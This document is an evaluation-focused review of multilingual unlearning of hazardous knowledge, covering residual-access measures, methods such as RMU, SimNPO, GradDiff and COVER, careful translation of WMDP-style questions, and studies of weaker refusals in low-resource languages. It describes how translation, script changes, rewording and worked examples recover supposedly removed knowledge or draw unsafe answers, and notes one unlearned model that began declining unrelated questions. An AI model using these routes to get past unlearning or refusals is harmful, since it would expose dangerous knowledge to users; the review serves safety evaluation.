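For each fine-tuned checkpoint, Skow and colleagues also trained a comparison model on the same material without the facts to be removed. This model shows how well a model can do by guessing. A model trained on no text about an author may still give "historical fiction" a reasonable probability as the genre.

The main measure is residual access, R:

R = (pU − pO) / (pFT − pO)

Each p is the average probability that a model gives to the pieces of the correct answer: pFT is for the fine-tuned model, which learned the facts, pU is for the unlearned model, and pO is for the comparison model. If pFT is 0.90, pO is 0.10 and pU is 0.30, then R is 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25, so a quarter of the gain from learning the facts remains. An R of 0 means the unlearned model matches one that was never trained on the facts, and an R of 1 means unlearning had no effect. The share removed is 1 −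 R.

R is based on probabilities averaged per token, so it does not measure the share of questions a model would answer correctly. An average of 0.5 on a ten-token answer means the model would produce that exact answer about once in 1,000 attempts.

A harsh unlearning method can appear to work in every language simply because it has badly damaged the model. To compare methods fairly, Skow and colleagues stopped each one as soon as it had removed at least 95% of the gain in the languages used for unlearning. All the methods had therefore reached about the same level of forgetting in those languages before the team tested other languages.

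### How far learning and removal spread

Learning a fact in one language raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.82 on average when both question and answer stayed in that language. When only the question was in another language, the gain was 0.47, and when both were, it was 0.09. This fits the earlier finding by Xiang and colleagues that models often understand a question in a second language but cannot express the answer in it. Some of the 0.47 may arise because an author's name could trigger a memorised answer even if the model barely understood the rest of the question.

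Skow and colleagues then compared three unlearning methods on the single-language copies. SimNPO trains the model to treat the correct answers as undesirable. GradDiff raises the model's error on the facts to remove and lowers it on the facts to keep. RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP, disturbs the model's internal activity.

| Result (%) | RMU | SimNPO | GradDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
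| Removed in the same language | 100.2 | 97.2 | 99.7 |
| Removed when only the question language changes | 91.1 | 91.0 | 96.4 |
| Removed when both question and answer languages change | 63.5 | 81.8 | 110.5 |
| Other languages with at least 90% removed | 18.0 | 30.0 | 71.1 |
| Access left in the worst language | 75.4 | 49.2 | 26.2 |

Removal with RMU, the method designed for hazardous knowledge, carried over least to other languages. It looked complete in the language of unlearning, but only 18% of other languages reached 90% removal, and the worst kept 75.4% of its access to the facts. Removal with GradDiff carried over most, partly because it overshot. It averaged 110.5%, which means the correct answers became less likely than in a model that had never seen them. Even so, the worst language kept more than a quarter of its access.

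These are shares of gains that were often small. If learning a fact in Spanish raised the probability of the Swahili answer by 0.20, keeping 75% of that gain leaves a gain of 0.15. A test that required complete answers in Swahili might find few of them.

The most access often survived in high-resource languages. It survived most in Russian for 27 of the 70 RMU checkpoints in this comparison, and in English for 10. An evaluator who tested only low-resource languages would have missed many of the largest gaps.

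Removal spread much less when the model had learned the facts in several languages. Skow and colleagues taught nine copies the facts in six languages each, then used SimNPO to unlearn them in one language at a time. Unlearning in English worked best for eight of the nine copies but left 64% to 77% of the access in the other five languages. In copies taught in one language, SimNPO left an average of about 18% of the access in other languages. The two experiments cover different languages, but the difference is large and fits earlier evidence that models often store a fact separately in each language they learn it in.

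Free-form answers show the same problem more directly. After English-only unlearning, the nine copies still gave the complete correct answer 55% of the time across their languages. An LLM judge graded these answers and agreed with a human reviewer on 95% of a sample.

This suggests that unlearning hazardous knowledge in English is least reliable for facts that appear in many languages in the model's training data. A fact found only in English papers should be easier to remove everywhere, although the model may keep most of its earlier access to that fact in some languages.

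### Scripts, wording and the language of the answer

Changing the script can matter as much as changing the language. Skow and colleagues tested this in Hindi, which people write in both Devanagari, its native script, and Latin letters. They trained a model to unlearn facts using questions in Latin letters and answers in Devanagari. For one question about an author's genre, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in Devanagari.

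Across 16 runs with two models and two methods, unlearning worked far better when the test used the same script as the unlearning questions. Swapping the scripts produced the same failure. The models had mostly lost the connection between one spelling of the question and the answer, but they kept the fact and the ability to write the answer.

There is weaker evidence that rewording a question within one language recovers removed facts. In one of Skow and colleagues' examples, an unlearned model gave the correct name a probability of 0.827 after a request beginning "Tell me" and 0.621 after a reordered question beginning "What is". They also ranked types of rewording by how often each gave the correct answer a higher probability than the others did. Changes to modal verbs ranked first, with a win rate of 67.6% after unlearning, but their win rate was 77.7% before it, so the ranking partly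 reflects which questions were already easier. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports that rewording rarely brought back removed facts, changing scores by between −3.7 and +1.6 percentage points.

The same study found that asking for the answer in a different language from the question revealed less than keeping both in the same language. In one setting, the average word overlap with the correct answer fell from 0.066 when question and answer shared a language to 0.024 when they did not. Switching the answer language helped in Xiang and colleagues' experiment, but they always switched to the language in which the model had learned the facts. An evaluator who does not know which language that was would do better to begin with questions and answers in the same language.

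### Choosing languages for unlearning

One remedy is to unlearn the facts in every language. When Skow and colleagues did this for all six languages their models had learned the facts in, complete correct answers fell to 14%, compared with 55% after English-only unlearning. Gibberish rose from 3% to 17% of answers to questions about the removed facts. Both methods did almost the same damage to facts the models should have kept, so the stronger objection is that developers would need good translations of the sensitive material into every language, which would be much harder for 174 languages than for six.

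An alternative, COVER, chooses a few languages whose combined effect should extend to the rest. It uses harmless questions and does not need the sensitive facts in the languages left out.

1. COVER runs the original model on the same harmless questions in every language and records its internal activity.
2. For each pair of languages, it measures how much closer a question is to its own translation than to the most similar unrelated question. A large margin suggests that the model represents the two languages in a similar way.
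3. For each possible set of languages, it finds the best-matching member for every language outside the set.
4. The simple version picks the set with the highest average match. The full version also considers features such as the worst match, and weights them using the results of earlier unlearning runs.

Choosing the languages as a set matters because the best individual languages may all affect the same related languages. Unlearning in Spanish, Italian and French, for example, might all affect Portuguese but do little for Hindi. With Llama, unlearning in the three individually strongest languages left complete correct answers in 32% of cases, compared with 26% for the set COVER chose. With Qwen, the two approaches tied.

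In tests on new facts about invented authors, COVER chose three languages from English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali and Swahili. Its choices reduced the average access remaining in the other three languages by between 7.8% and 27.3%, compared with the average across all possible choices. Between 27% and 45% of the access still remained. In one of the two Llama tests, reusing the best set of languages from an earlier request worked considerably better than COVER.

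The gains nearly disappeared on real news articles with human translations, where COVER lowered the remaining access by 6.1% for Tiny Aya and 2.6% for Qwen when prompts began at the start of an article, and by 2.0% and 0.9% when they began partway through. COVER makes better use of a limited translation budget, but developers who use it still have to test the languages it leaves out.

### Why studies disagree about transfer

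Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Multilingual Amnesia* that unlearning mostly affects only the language in which it is done. They taught a larger model, Aya-Expanse 8B, about invented authors in ten languages, then made it unlearn two of them in one language at a time. In one example, after unlearning in English, the model named a false award when asked in English about an author's prizes, but correctly named the Prix Goncourt when asked in French.

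Teaching the facts in all ten languages probably explains much of the difference from Skow and colleagues' single-language results. Their six-language experiment is more comparable, and in it they also found that most of the access to the facts remained in other languages.

Farashah and colleagues also used a different measure, dividing the probability of the correct answer after unlearning by its probability before. This ratio fell to 0.38 in Russian after unlearning in English, and to 0.20 in English after unlearning in Russian. Unlike R, the ratio doesn't subtract what a model could guess, so it can make removal look less complete. For example, if the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.34 and a model that never saw the facts scores 0.20, the ratio is 0.38 but R is 0.20.

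Removal tended to spread further between languages with similar grammar. Grammatical similarity predicted this spread better than similarity of sound, but the correlations were only 0.35 to 0.40, so grammar accounts for at most about 16% of the variation. Even if unlearning had worked in Spanish, a developer could not safely assume it had worked in Italian.

Farashah and colleagues got a very different result for national stereotypes. Unlearning in English made the model choose stereotyped answers less often in all ten languages. But the training rewarded it for choosing "Unknown" instead, and without an extra safeguard it also began giving neutral answers to unrelated questions. The model may have learned a general tendency to decline to answer, which can spread across languages without removing any knowledge.

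Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, tested unlearning across English, Spanish, Italian, and both native and romanized versions of Hindi and Chinese. They correctly report that most methods fail outside the language of unlearning. However, on the three multilingual models in their main comparison, those methods also failed the same test when both unlearning and testing were in English, so their failure in Spanish provides little evidence about whether unlearning transfers between languages.

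The exception was UNLEARN, Lizzo and Heck's own method, which identifies the directions in the model's weights that encode the unwanted facts and removes them. The researchers counted forgetting as successful if a statistical test found no clear difference from a reference model (p > 0.1). After unlearning in English, Llama 3 passed in Spanish (0.197), Italian (0.249) and romanized Hindi (0.174) but not in native-script Hindi (0.040). The newer Llama 4 came closer in native-script Hindi (0.085) but still failed. Passing is weaker evidence than a low R, because a test can miss a difference that exists.

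Lizzo and Heck also split the relevant directions into those shared by all the languages and those specific to one. Removing the shared directions made the model forget the facts in every language, while removing those specific to one language mainly affected that language. If this holds for other kinds of knowledge, the choice of method could matter more than the choice of languages.

The two studies report different results for Hindi. Unlearning in romanized Hindi with UNLEARN also worked when tested in the native script, whereas the methods Skow and colleagues used barely affected answers to native-script questions. UNLEARN may reach the shared part of the fact when the other methods do not. The difference could also come from the tests, since Skow and colleagues changed only the script of the question.

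The Knowledge Persistence Score in *Knowledge Beyond Language* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is closer to what an evaluator with an English-only test needs to know. It starts with the removed facts that a model gets wrong in one language, called the base language, and gives the share of them that the model gets right in another language, averaged over the other languages. A score of 0 means that the model got none of these facts right in any other language.

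The researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B facts about 200 invented people in eight languages, then had it unlearn the facts about some of those people in all eight. They also tested it in Afrikaans and Spanish, which they had not used in either step. The table shows the scores for NPO, an unlearning method.

| Share of people removed | English base, other taught languages | English base, untaught languages | Average base, other taught languages | Average base, untaught languages |
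|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 3% | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 5% | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

English was the most reliable base language, because the model was less likely to answer correctly in another language after failing in English than after failing in Tamil or Hebrew. Yet at the two larger removal sizes, when it failed in English, it still answered correctly in another taught language 17% of the time on average. The share of facts it could give in at least one of those languages is at least that high, and probably higher, because 17% is an average across languages.

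These scores include some lucky guesses, since Hwang and colleagues did not subtract the score an untaught model would get. They also come from a favourable case, because the team unlearned the facts in every language it had taught them in. A developer who unlearned only in English would probably leave more of the knowledge in the model.

### Tests on hazardous knowledge

Almost all of this evidence comes from experiments on invented people, short biographies and ordinary documents. Researchers taught small models most of this material in a brief round of extra training. A model learns virology or network security during its main training, from many texts that overlap with harmless science. That could make the knowledge harder to remove in any language, or it could mean that removing the shared science damages every language at once. The experiments with invented authors cannot show which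 is more likely.

Earlier tests of unlearned models on WMDP mostly changed the prompt but kept it in English. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that simply rewording questions or providing five worked examples could raise accuracy on unlearning benchmarks more than tenfold. On a four-option test, a tenfold rise is possible only if accuracy starts at 10% or less, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Some of the recovery may therefore have come from the model giving valid answers again.

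In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) translated WMDP biology questions and tested a version of Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU on them in 11 languages. Translation did not bring the knowledge back. With the most probable letter taken as its answer, the model scored 30.7% in English, and its scores in the other languages ranged from 26.2% in Bengali to 30.9% in Arabic. With 1,273 questions, differences of two or three points could easily be chance.

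A second version of Zephyr-7B, unlearned with a method called ELM, scored 30.2% in English. Its score rose most in Farsi, to 32.8% in one of the study's analyses and 36.2% in another. Mistral and Llama models unlearned with ELM showed no similar rise in Farsi. Jang and colleagues also found that irrelevant Hindi text raised one unlearned model's WMDP biology score.

These results are mildly reassuring, but Zephyr-7B is a poor model for this test because it is built on Mistral-7B, which Lizzo and Heck class as English-only. It may have been unable to answer many of the translated questions even before unlearning, and the study's tables don't include the original model's scores on those questions.

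The Korean result is hard to interpret without the original model's Korean score. In English, the original model scored 66.5% and the RMU version 30.7%, so the RMU version kept about 14% of the original's score above guessing. In Korean, the RMU version scored 29.5%. If the original would have scored 60% in Korean, the RMU version kept about 13% there, but if the original would have scored 35%, it kept about 45%. To tell these cases apart, evaluators would have to run the translated questions on a strongly multilingual model before and after unlearning in English.

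## Translating multiple-choice hazard questions

No multilingual version of WMDP appears to be public, so an evaluator who wants to ask its questions in Hindi or Korean has to translate them. This makes a low score harder to interpret, because the model may have failed to recall the facts in the new language or the translator may have introduced errors into the questions.

Many researchers have used harmless substitutes instead, such as the invented authors in Xiang and colleagues' experiment. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) uses chemistry questions from a professionally translated academic exam as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge.

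Partial translations of WMDP exist. Jang and colleagues made an 11-language version of the biology questions, and Doshi and Stickland translated biology and cybersecurity questions to test two small models after unlearning. For each model, Doshi and Stickland published only the rewording, translation or set of worked examples that raised the score most. The table shows the four WMDP results where a translation raised it most. LLMU is an unlearning method that raises the model's error on unwanted text. The last column is the score divided by the accuracy on answered questions.

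| Model, method and subject | Language | Score, English → translated (%) | Accuracy when it answered (%) | Share answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, LLMU, biology | Hindi | 3.0 → 37.4 | 59.4 → 48.6 | 5 → 77 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU, biology | Hindi | 14.6 → 29.3 | 39.1 → 32.1 | 37 → 91 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU, biology | Bengali | 18.5 → 25.4 | 68.9 → 33.3 | 27 → 76 |
| Llama 3 8B, LLMU, cybersecurity | Farsi | 1.0 → 17.8 | 51.4 → 46.8 | 2 → 38 |

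Translation made the models answer far more often, but their answers were less accurate in every case. Much of the apparent recovery therefore came from models giving valid answers again. Still, Llama answered nearly 1,000 questions in Hindi and got 48.6% of them right, which is far above guessing. Some biology knowledge had therefore survived unlearning, and the model could express it in Hindi. The few questions it answered in English also suggest this, so a test that forced it to choose a letter might have found that knowledge without translation.

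### From an English item to a translated one

The evaluator first draws a random sample of items from each topic and checks the English answer key for mistakes, since these will carry over into the translation. With 400 items, a score of 55% has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 2.5 percentage points. Questions that depend on an English abbreviation or one country's regulations may not work in translation. If the evaluator drops them, they also have to be left out of the English comparison. Questions made mostly of program code barely change in translation, so the evaluator should keep their scores separate from those for prose questions.

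Next, a bilingual specialist writes a glossary with one translation for each technical term. The element silicon is "Silizium" in German, for example, while the similar-looking "Silikon" means silicone, the rubbery sealant. The glossary also lists what should stay unchanged, such as formulas, Latin species names and software commands. It covers numbers too, because a German reader takes "1.500" to mean fifteen hundred, and a German "Billion" is a thousand times larger than an American one.

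Errors like these occur in widely used tests. *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) reports several in Ukrainian versions of MMLU, the English exam on which Global MMLU is based. "Aquatic organism" was translated with a word that means "watery", as in watery soup, and "lifespan" was translated as "life cycle". In the answer option "Only I", the Roman numeral was translated as the Ukrainian pronoun for "I".

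English terms left untranslated are harder to judge. Barati and colleagues sampled 460 answers from each of two machine-translated versions of their test and found exact English text in 116 and 179 of them, respectively. Many were acceptable, because names, formulas and acronyms often stay in English. In the first version, an LLM judge gave the untranslated answers an average of 99 points out of 100, higher than the translated ones. In the second, the untranslated answers averaged 89 and the translated ones 97. The second version had better questions and passages than the first but no clear improvement in its answers, and its Thai answers scored 31 points lower. Multiple-choice options are similarly short, so a test could have a good average score even if some options are badly translated. Even an acceptable English term can be a problem if it appears in only one of four options, because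 that option stands out.

Translators should translate a question and its options together. Yukhymenko and colleagues criticise Global MMLU for translating them separately, which left grammatical mismatches in languages such as Ukrainian. Grammar can also give away the answer. In one of their examples, the model must choose whether a bed or a blanket escaped damage from wine. Ukrainian past-tense verbs agree with the gender of their subject, and "bed" is neuter while "blanket" is feminine, so a neuter verb reveals that the answer is the bed. They printed all the possible verb endings so that the sentence fits either option.

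In back-translation, someone who has not seen the original translates the item back into English, and the evaluator compares the two English versions. This would probably catch "life cycle", but it could miss the Roman numeral, because the mistaken Ukrainian phrase translates back as "Only I". It would also miss the clue about the bed, because English verbs do not show gender. Back-translation is useful as a low-effort first filter, but matching English versions do not show that the item works.

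Asking a model to check its own translation is no substitute either. When Yukhymenko and colleagues added such a check, an automatic score for English–Ukrainian translation quality fell slightly on one test, from 0.827 to 0.821, and stayed the same on another. They warn that a model told to look for errors may invent them.

The next check needs someone who knows both languages and the subject. *HealMed* (2026), a medical test in nine languages, is a good model for this step. One bilingual medical expert rated each machine translation for accuracy, fluency and completeness, then corrected it. A second expert independently rated the uncorrected translation, checked the corrections and fixed any remaining errors.

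Review matters most where machine translation is weak. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found errors in 71% of a sample of safety prompts that a language model had translated into Bengali, and in 36% of those in Malay. Its full process, in which a model assesses each translation against the needs of the task and refines the poor ones, cut these rates to 12% and 3%. Those prompts had to sound natural and fit the local culture, so error rates for technical exam questions could be quite different.

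Even an accurate translation can leave an item with no correct answer or with two. English has separate words for "safety" and "security", but the usual German word for both is "Sicherheit", so a cybersecurity question with both words as options could end up with two identical choices. To catch this, a specialist who has not seen the answer key should answer the translated item and mark any other option they could defend. *Cross-Lingual Pitfalls* (2025) includes a similar check, in which people judged whether each translated question kept the meaning and the answer of the English one.

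A pilot on perhaps 50 items and several models can reveal problems with marking. For example, a model answering in Russian may write the Cyrillic letter А, which looks the same as the Latin A but is a different character, so software may mark a correct answer wrong. The evaluator can also show the models the options without the question. If they do better than guessing in translation but not in English, the translated options are giving the answers away. This test misses clues that link the question to an option, like the Ukrainian verb. To check for those, a native speaker with no training in the subject could try the full items, and should do no better than a similar person working in English.

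For the final scores, the evaluator runs the same items in both languages with the same model settings and option order. The evaluator also needs to count unanswered questions separately, because otherwise a result like Llama's 3% looks like a lack of knowledge.

### How much translation quality changes scores

Language models now translate technical prose well enough to preserve most of its content. *Science Across Languages* (2025) tested this by quizzing a model on six scientific articles, in fields from archaeology to quantum optics. The model scored 97.3% with the English originals and averaged more than 91% even in the lowest-scoring languages. However, readers can often work out a mistranslated word from the rest of an article, which is harder in an exam question that may depend entirely on that word.

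Bad grammar alone can lower scores. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (Semenov and Sennrich, 2025) studies a test that inserts names into fixed sentence templates. The Russian template, for example, used a masculine verb to say that the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya, a woman, was born. The paper compares these sentences with versions that Google Translate or ChatGPT translated as whole sentences. The table shows how often Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, ranked the correct ending above all the wrong ones (up to 50).

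| Language | Template (%) | Google Translate (%) | ChatGPT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 51.2 | 58.6 | 54.5 |
| Czech | 57.9 | 67.0 | 61.5 |
| Ukrainian | 48.8 | 52.5 | 49.2 |
| Croatian | 70.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 |

In Czech, translating whole sentences raised the score by nine points, so comparing the template-based score with English would have understated the model's knowledge. Croatian showed no such gain. ChatGPT did worse than Google Translate in all four languages, even though Semenov and Sennrich had given it approved translations of the names. This suggests that a glossary cannot make up for other weaknesses in a translation. Newer models may be less affected by bad grammar.

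Yukhymenko and colleagues retranslated four tests, including MMLU and Winogrande, with methods that generate several candidate translations. In one method, a model ranks five candidates repeatedly, so that each appears in every position, and then corrects the winner. Four small and mid-sized models scored an average of 0.9 points higher on the new versions of MMLU than on existing translations, and 3.4 points higher on Winogrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank puzzles.

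A translation that gives away answers will also raise scores, so a higher score does not prove that a translation is better. Removing the clues from Winogrande should, if anything, have lowered scores. A direct comparison of two Ukrainian translations of MMLU provides better evidence. An LLM judge rated the new translation better for 62% of questions and the Global MMLU translation better for 14%, and rated the rest as ties.

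In Bulgarian, all four models scored higher on a professional translation of Winogrande than on the automated one, and three of the four did so on MMLU. On the other two tests, all four scored higher on the automated version.

HealMed measured the effect of expert revision more directly by running 14 models on the machine translations and the corrected versions of the same questions. As a control, the English questions were also run twice, and those scores moved by only 0.2 points. After adjusting for that, multiple-choice and similar scores changed by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, with some rising and others falling. The experts had rated the machine translations above 4.7 out of 5 on average for accuracy, fluency and completeness, so a high average rating is evidently not enough to show that scores will hold steady after revision.

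Those figures average the size of each change and ignore its direction, so random changes cannot cancel out. The nine source tests contributed only about 110 questions each on average, so a few changed answers could move a test's score by several points. But changes were smaller in all the higher-resource languages, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the difference. The effect of translation quality was also small compared with the total fall in performance. Accuracy on *HealMed* was 15.4 points lower in Swahili than in English and 28.9 points lower in Zulu, even after two experts had reviewed every question.

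Translation may lower accuracy most on hard questions. In *MDK12-Bench*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that accepts text and images, on English and Chinese versions of school exam questions. Its accuracy was similar in both languages on easy and medium questions but clearly lower in Chinese on hard ones, especially in mathematics and physics. The team suggests that formulas, technical terms and long chains of reasoning leave more room for translation errors, and that the model may be sensitive to small changes in wording.

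This result has an unusual weakness: the Chinese version in this comparison was a translation of a translation, because the exams were originally in Chinese and the researchers had translated them into English. Running the original Chinese questions as well would have shown how much of the loss came from translation. The hard-question pattern still matters for tests like WMDP, which contain many specialist terms. An evaluator should check enough hard items to see whether translation damaged them more often than easier ones.

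### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a model answers 70% of WMDP's 1,273 biology items correctly in English and 55% in translation. Corrected for guessing, these scores are 0.60 and 0.40. The corrected score fell by a third, although the raw score fell by only about a fifth.

The standard error of the translated score is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 1,273), or about 1.4 points, so chance cannot explain a drop of 15 points. Bad translation could. If a share e of the items is broken and the model guesses on them, its expected score is:

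(1 − e) × 0.70 + e × 0.25

If 10% of the items were broken, the score would be 65.5%. If a third were broken, it would be 55%, which would explain the whole drop without any loss of knowledge.

Some errors lower the score more than this. If a mistranslation makes a different option correct, a model that knows the subject will choose that option and be marked wrong. The model in this example knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest, so it would score only 10% on such items. Errors of this kind in a quarter of the items would be enough to explain the drop. Other errors reveal the answer and raise the score, which can partly offset this effect.

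Pairing means comparing results on the same item in both languages. The example could produce these counts:

| | Right in translation | Wrong in translation |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 605 | 286 |
| Wrong in English | 95 | 287 |

Pairing each item with its translation reduces the standard error of the 15-point difference from 1.9 points to about 1.5, because an item that is hard in one language tends to be hard in the other. But pairing cannot show why the score fell, because the expected counts would be the same whether translation had broken a random third of the items or the model could not recall a third of its facts in the second language.

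To tell these explanations apart, specialists have to read the questions, ideally the 286 that the model got right only in English. If broken items caused the whole drop, about 78% of this group should be broken, or about 39 in a sample of 50. If only 10% of the test is broken and the rest of the drop is a real loss, about 23% of the group should be broken, or about 12 in a sample of 50. The specialists should not know which items the model missed, since people who expect a fault are more likely to find one, so the evaluator can mix in items from the other three groups.

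The evaluator also needs a random sample of the whole test to estimate how common broken items are. Suppose specialists examine 200 items and find 20 broken. The true share is probably between 7% and 15%, and broken items explain about 4.5 points of the drop, or 7 at most. On the sound items, the model would score about 58% in translation, compared with 70% in English, so most of the drop would be a real difference in performance. The evaluator can confirm this by repairing the broken items and rerunning them, as the HealMed team did.

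Testing several models makes possible translation errors easier to find. If every model gets an item right in English but wrong in translation, a bad translation is a likely cause. Item response models can formalise this comparison by jointly estimating the difficulty of each item and the ability of each model tested.

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) compares 25 models on matching items in English and 13 other languages. Average accuracy was 3.5 points lower in the other languages than in English (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 4.0). On human translations, the average loss was 4.1 points, and the loss in Swahili was 8.8 points. If machine translation errors had caused most of the loss, it should have been smaller on human translations, although the two averages may not cover the same questions.

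### Translated and natively written questions

Translated items work well for testing whether a model can give the same fact in another language. Xiang and colleagues defend their closely matching translations on the grounds that differences in wording or detail would have made the languages harder to compare. But a translated WMDP would miss knowledge found mainly in other languages.

Native writers can fill this gap, but questions written in Korean, for example, may be harder than WMDP, so the two scores are not comparable. Translating the Korean questions into English, as Hupkes and Bogoychev did with their local questions, solves this because each question then exists in both languages.

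*PersianMedQA* (2025) uses this design with Persian medical questions. Most models did better on the English translations, including models built for Persian. However, each model answered 3% to 10% of the questions correctly only in Persian. The researchers read these questions and found that many depended on local context that translation had removed.

Guessing could account for much of that share. On a four-option test, a model that guesses independently in each language on 30% of the questions would get 5.6% of all questions right in Persian but wrong in English. The result is still a reason not to translate every question into English before testing a model, since translation may remove details the model needs.

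Ning and colleagues used transcreation, which falls between translation and native writing and adapts a text to the local culture. It works well for safety prompts, which test how a model reacts to a realistic request. It is riskier for knowledge questions, because replacing a foreign regulation or product with a local one may change the fact being tested. Adapted questions therefore belong with natively written ones and should not count as pairs with their originals.

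### Translated copies of public questions

WMDP has been public since 2024, so its questions and answers may be in a model's training data. This contamination can inflate the model's score and distort comparisons between languages. A model that has memorised an English question and its answer may fail the Korean translation because it lacks the underlying knowledge of biology, and its lower Korean score would then look like a language gap.

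In the worked example, suppose experts rewrite the English questions so that memorised wording no longer helps, and the model's score falls from 70% to 60%. The gap with the translated score of 55% would then shrink from 15 points to 5. Rewriting can also make questions harder, so the evaluator should check the new versions as carefully as the translations. Shuffling the options is a simpler test, but it would detect only a model that had memorised the answer's letter.

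Zhou and colleagues' exam results are consistent with contamination but do not prove it. Models scored roughly 12 points lower on the newest exams than on the oldest, which had more time to end up in their training data, but the newer exams may also have covered less familiar material. When the researchers altered both the wording and the images of questions, six models lost between 1 and 17 points, but some of that loss could come from the altered images.

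A second problem is that translated copies of test questions can remain in training data. Developers often remove test questions by searching for matching strings, and a search for the English wording will not find a Korean copy. Training on that copy could raise the model's Korean score without teaching it much biology, and could raise its English score too if the answers carry over between languages. An evaluator who sees equal scores might then conclude that knowledge transfers well between the two languages when the model had memorised the test in both.

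The safest approach is to keep new translations private and include some questions that have never appeared online in any language. Li and colleagues kept the most sensitive material out of WMDP, so translating the public questions should add little danger, but translators need to handle unpublished hazard questions securely. A developer with a private translated set can search its training data for both the translated and English wording and report how many matches it found.

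## Whether models refuse less often outside English

The language of a question can affect both how often a model refuses and how often it is able to answer correctly. Suppose a model can answer 80 of 100 questions in English but refuses 40% of them, while in Swahili it can answer only 60 but refuses 10%. If it is equally likely to refuse questions it can and can't answer, it will score 48 in English and 54 in Swahili. An evaluator who counts refusals as errors would wrongly conclude that the model can answer more questions in Swahili.

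Refusals can also change while a model's knowledge stays the same. For its system card on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic sent the same model harmful requests in seven languages, with and without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message). The model's responses were harmless 94.67% of the time without a system prompt and 99.53% of the time with the one from Anthropic's consumer website.

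Anthropic combines the seven languages into one figure, which could hide a weak result in one of them. If each language counted equally, an average of 94.67% could mean 98% in six languages and about 75% in the seventh. None of the seven is a low-resource language such as Swahili.

Refusals matter most in free-form tests, because the standard WMDP set-up gives the model no chance to decline.

### Studies that find weaker refusals

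Work from 2023 found weaker refusals in low-resource languages. In one early study, cited in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), prompts in these languages were about three times as likely to draw harmful content as prompts in high-resource languages. Small open models still show a large gap. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three of them in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba. The refusal rate fell much more for Qwen2.5-7B (85.6% to 28.8%) than for Gemma-2-9B (94.5% to 70.3%). *LSR* (2026) reports a similar drop, from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four West African languages.

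A model might fail to refuse because it does not recognise that a request is harmful. Aziz and colleagues tested this by deriving a harmfulness score from the models' internal activity on requests in high-resource languages, then applying it to the other languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, so the models could distinguish the two. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower overall and were less likely to reach the level at which the models usually refuse.

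Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, measured unsafe answers instead of refusals. Gaikwad gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 75 English prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts, and 375 machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A small classifier labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The model gave no unsafe answers to the English prompts and 35 (9.3%) to the translated ones.

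The model gave no unsafe answers to the 75 English prompts, but its true rate could still be above zero. A model that answers unsafely 4% of the time would give no unsafe answers in about one of every 20 runs of 75 prompts. The lowest rate in another language was 6.7%, in Tagalog, so the real gap between English and Tagalog could be small.

Gaikwad's significance test treats the 375 translated prompts as independent, but they are the same 75 requests in five languages. Comparing each request with its own translation avoids this problem. Eight requests drew an unsafe answer in Swahili but not in English, and none did the reverse. If language made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. For Tagalog, where the split was five to none, the figure is about 6%.

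The classifier's errors are a bigger uncertainty. For example, no Yoruba speaker checked the seven Yoruba answers it labelled unsafe. Gaikwad checked the translations by keeping only prompts on which two translation programs broadly agreed, and this changed the rates by at most 2.4 points.

Gaikwad also excluded 25 requests for copyrighted text, because the model's inability to comply in Yoruba would have looked like good behaviour on a safety test. The model would reproduce English song lyrics on request but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. The same problem applies to requests for hazardous knowledge.

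In *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave three open models 280 prompts in English and five Indic languages. Fluent student reviewers corrected the machine translations. An LLM judge decided separately whether each response was a refusal and whether it was harmful. The last column of the table shows the share of responses that were neither.

| Language | Refused (%) | Harmful (%) | Neither (%) |
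|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3 | 4.7 | 56.0 |
| Hindi | 43.8 | 6.1 | 50.1 |
| Marathi | 40.7 | 10.4 | 48.9 |
| Assamese | 29.9 | 10.2 | 59.9 |
| Gujarati | 22.0 | 22.0 | 56.0 |
| Kannada | 21.4 | 21.1 | 57.5 |

Harmful answers were more than four times as common in Gujarati and Kannada as in English. Llama-3-8B gave most of the harmful answers in those two languages, at a rate above 45% in each, so the other two models can have averaged no more than about 11%. In Hindi, the models refused slightly more often than in English but also gave slightly more harmful answers, so the two rates can rise together.

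Shukla and colleagues describe a complete collapse of safety in the Indic languages, but the English refusal rate they use for comparison, 82.7%, comes from a different study. Their own English rate was 39.3%, and refusals fell from that by nearly half in Gujarati and Kannada, by a quarter in Assamese, and not at all in Hindi or Marathi.

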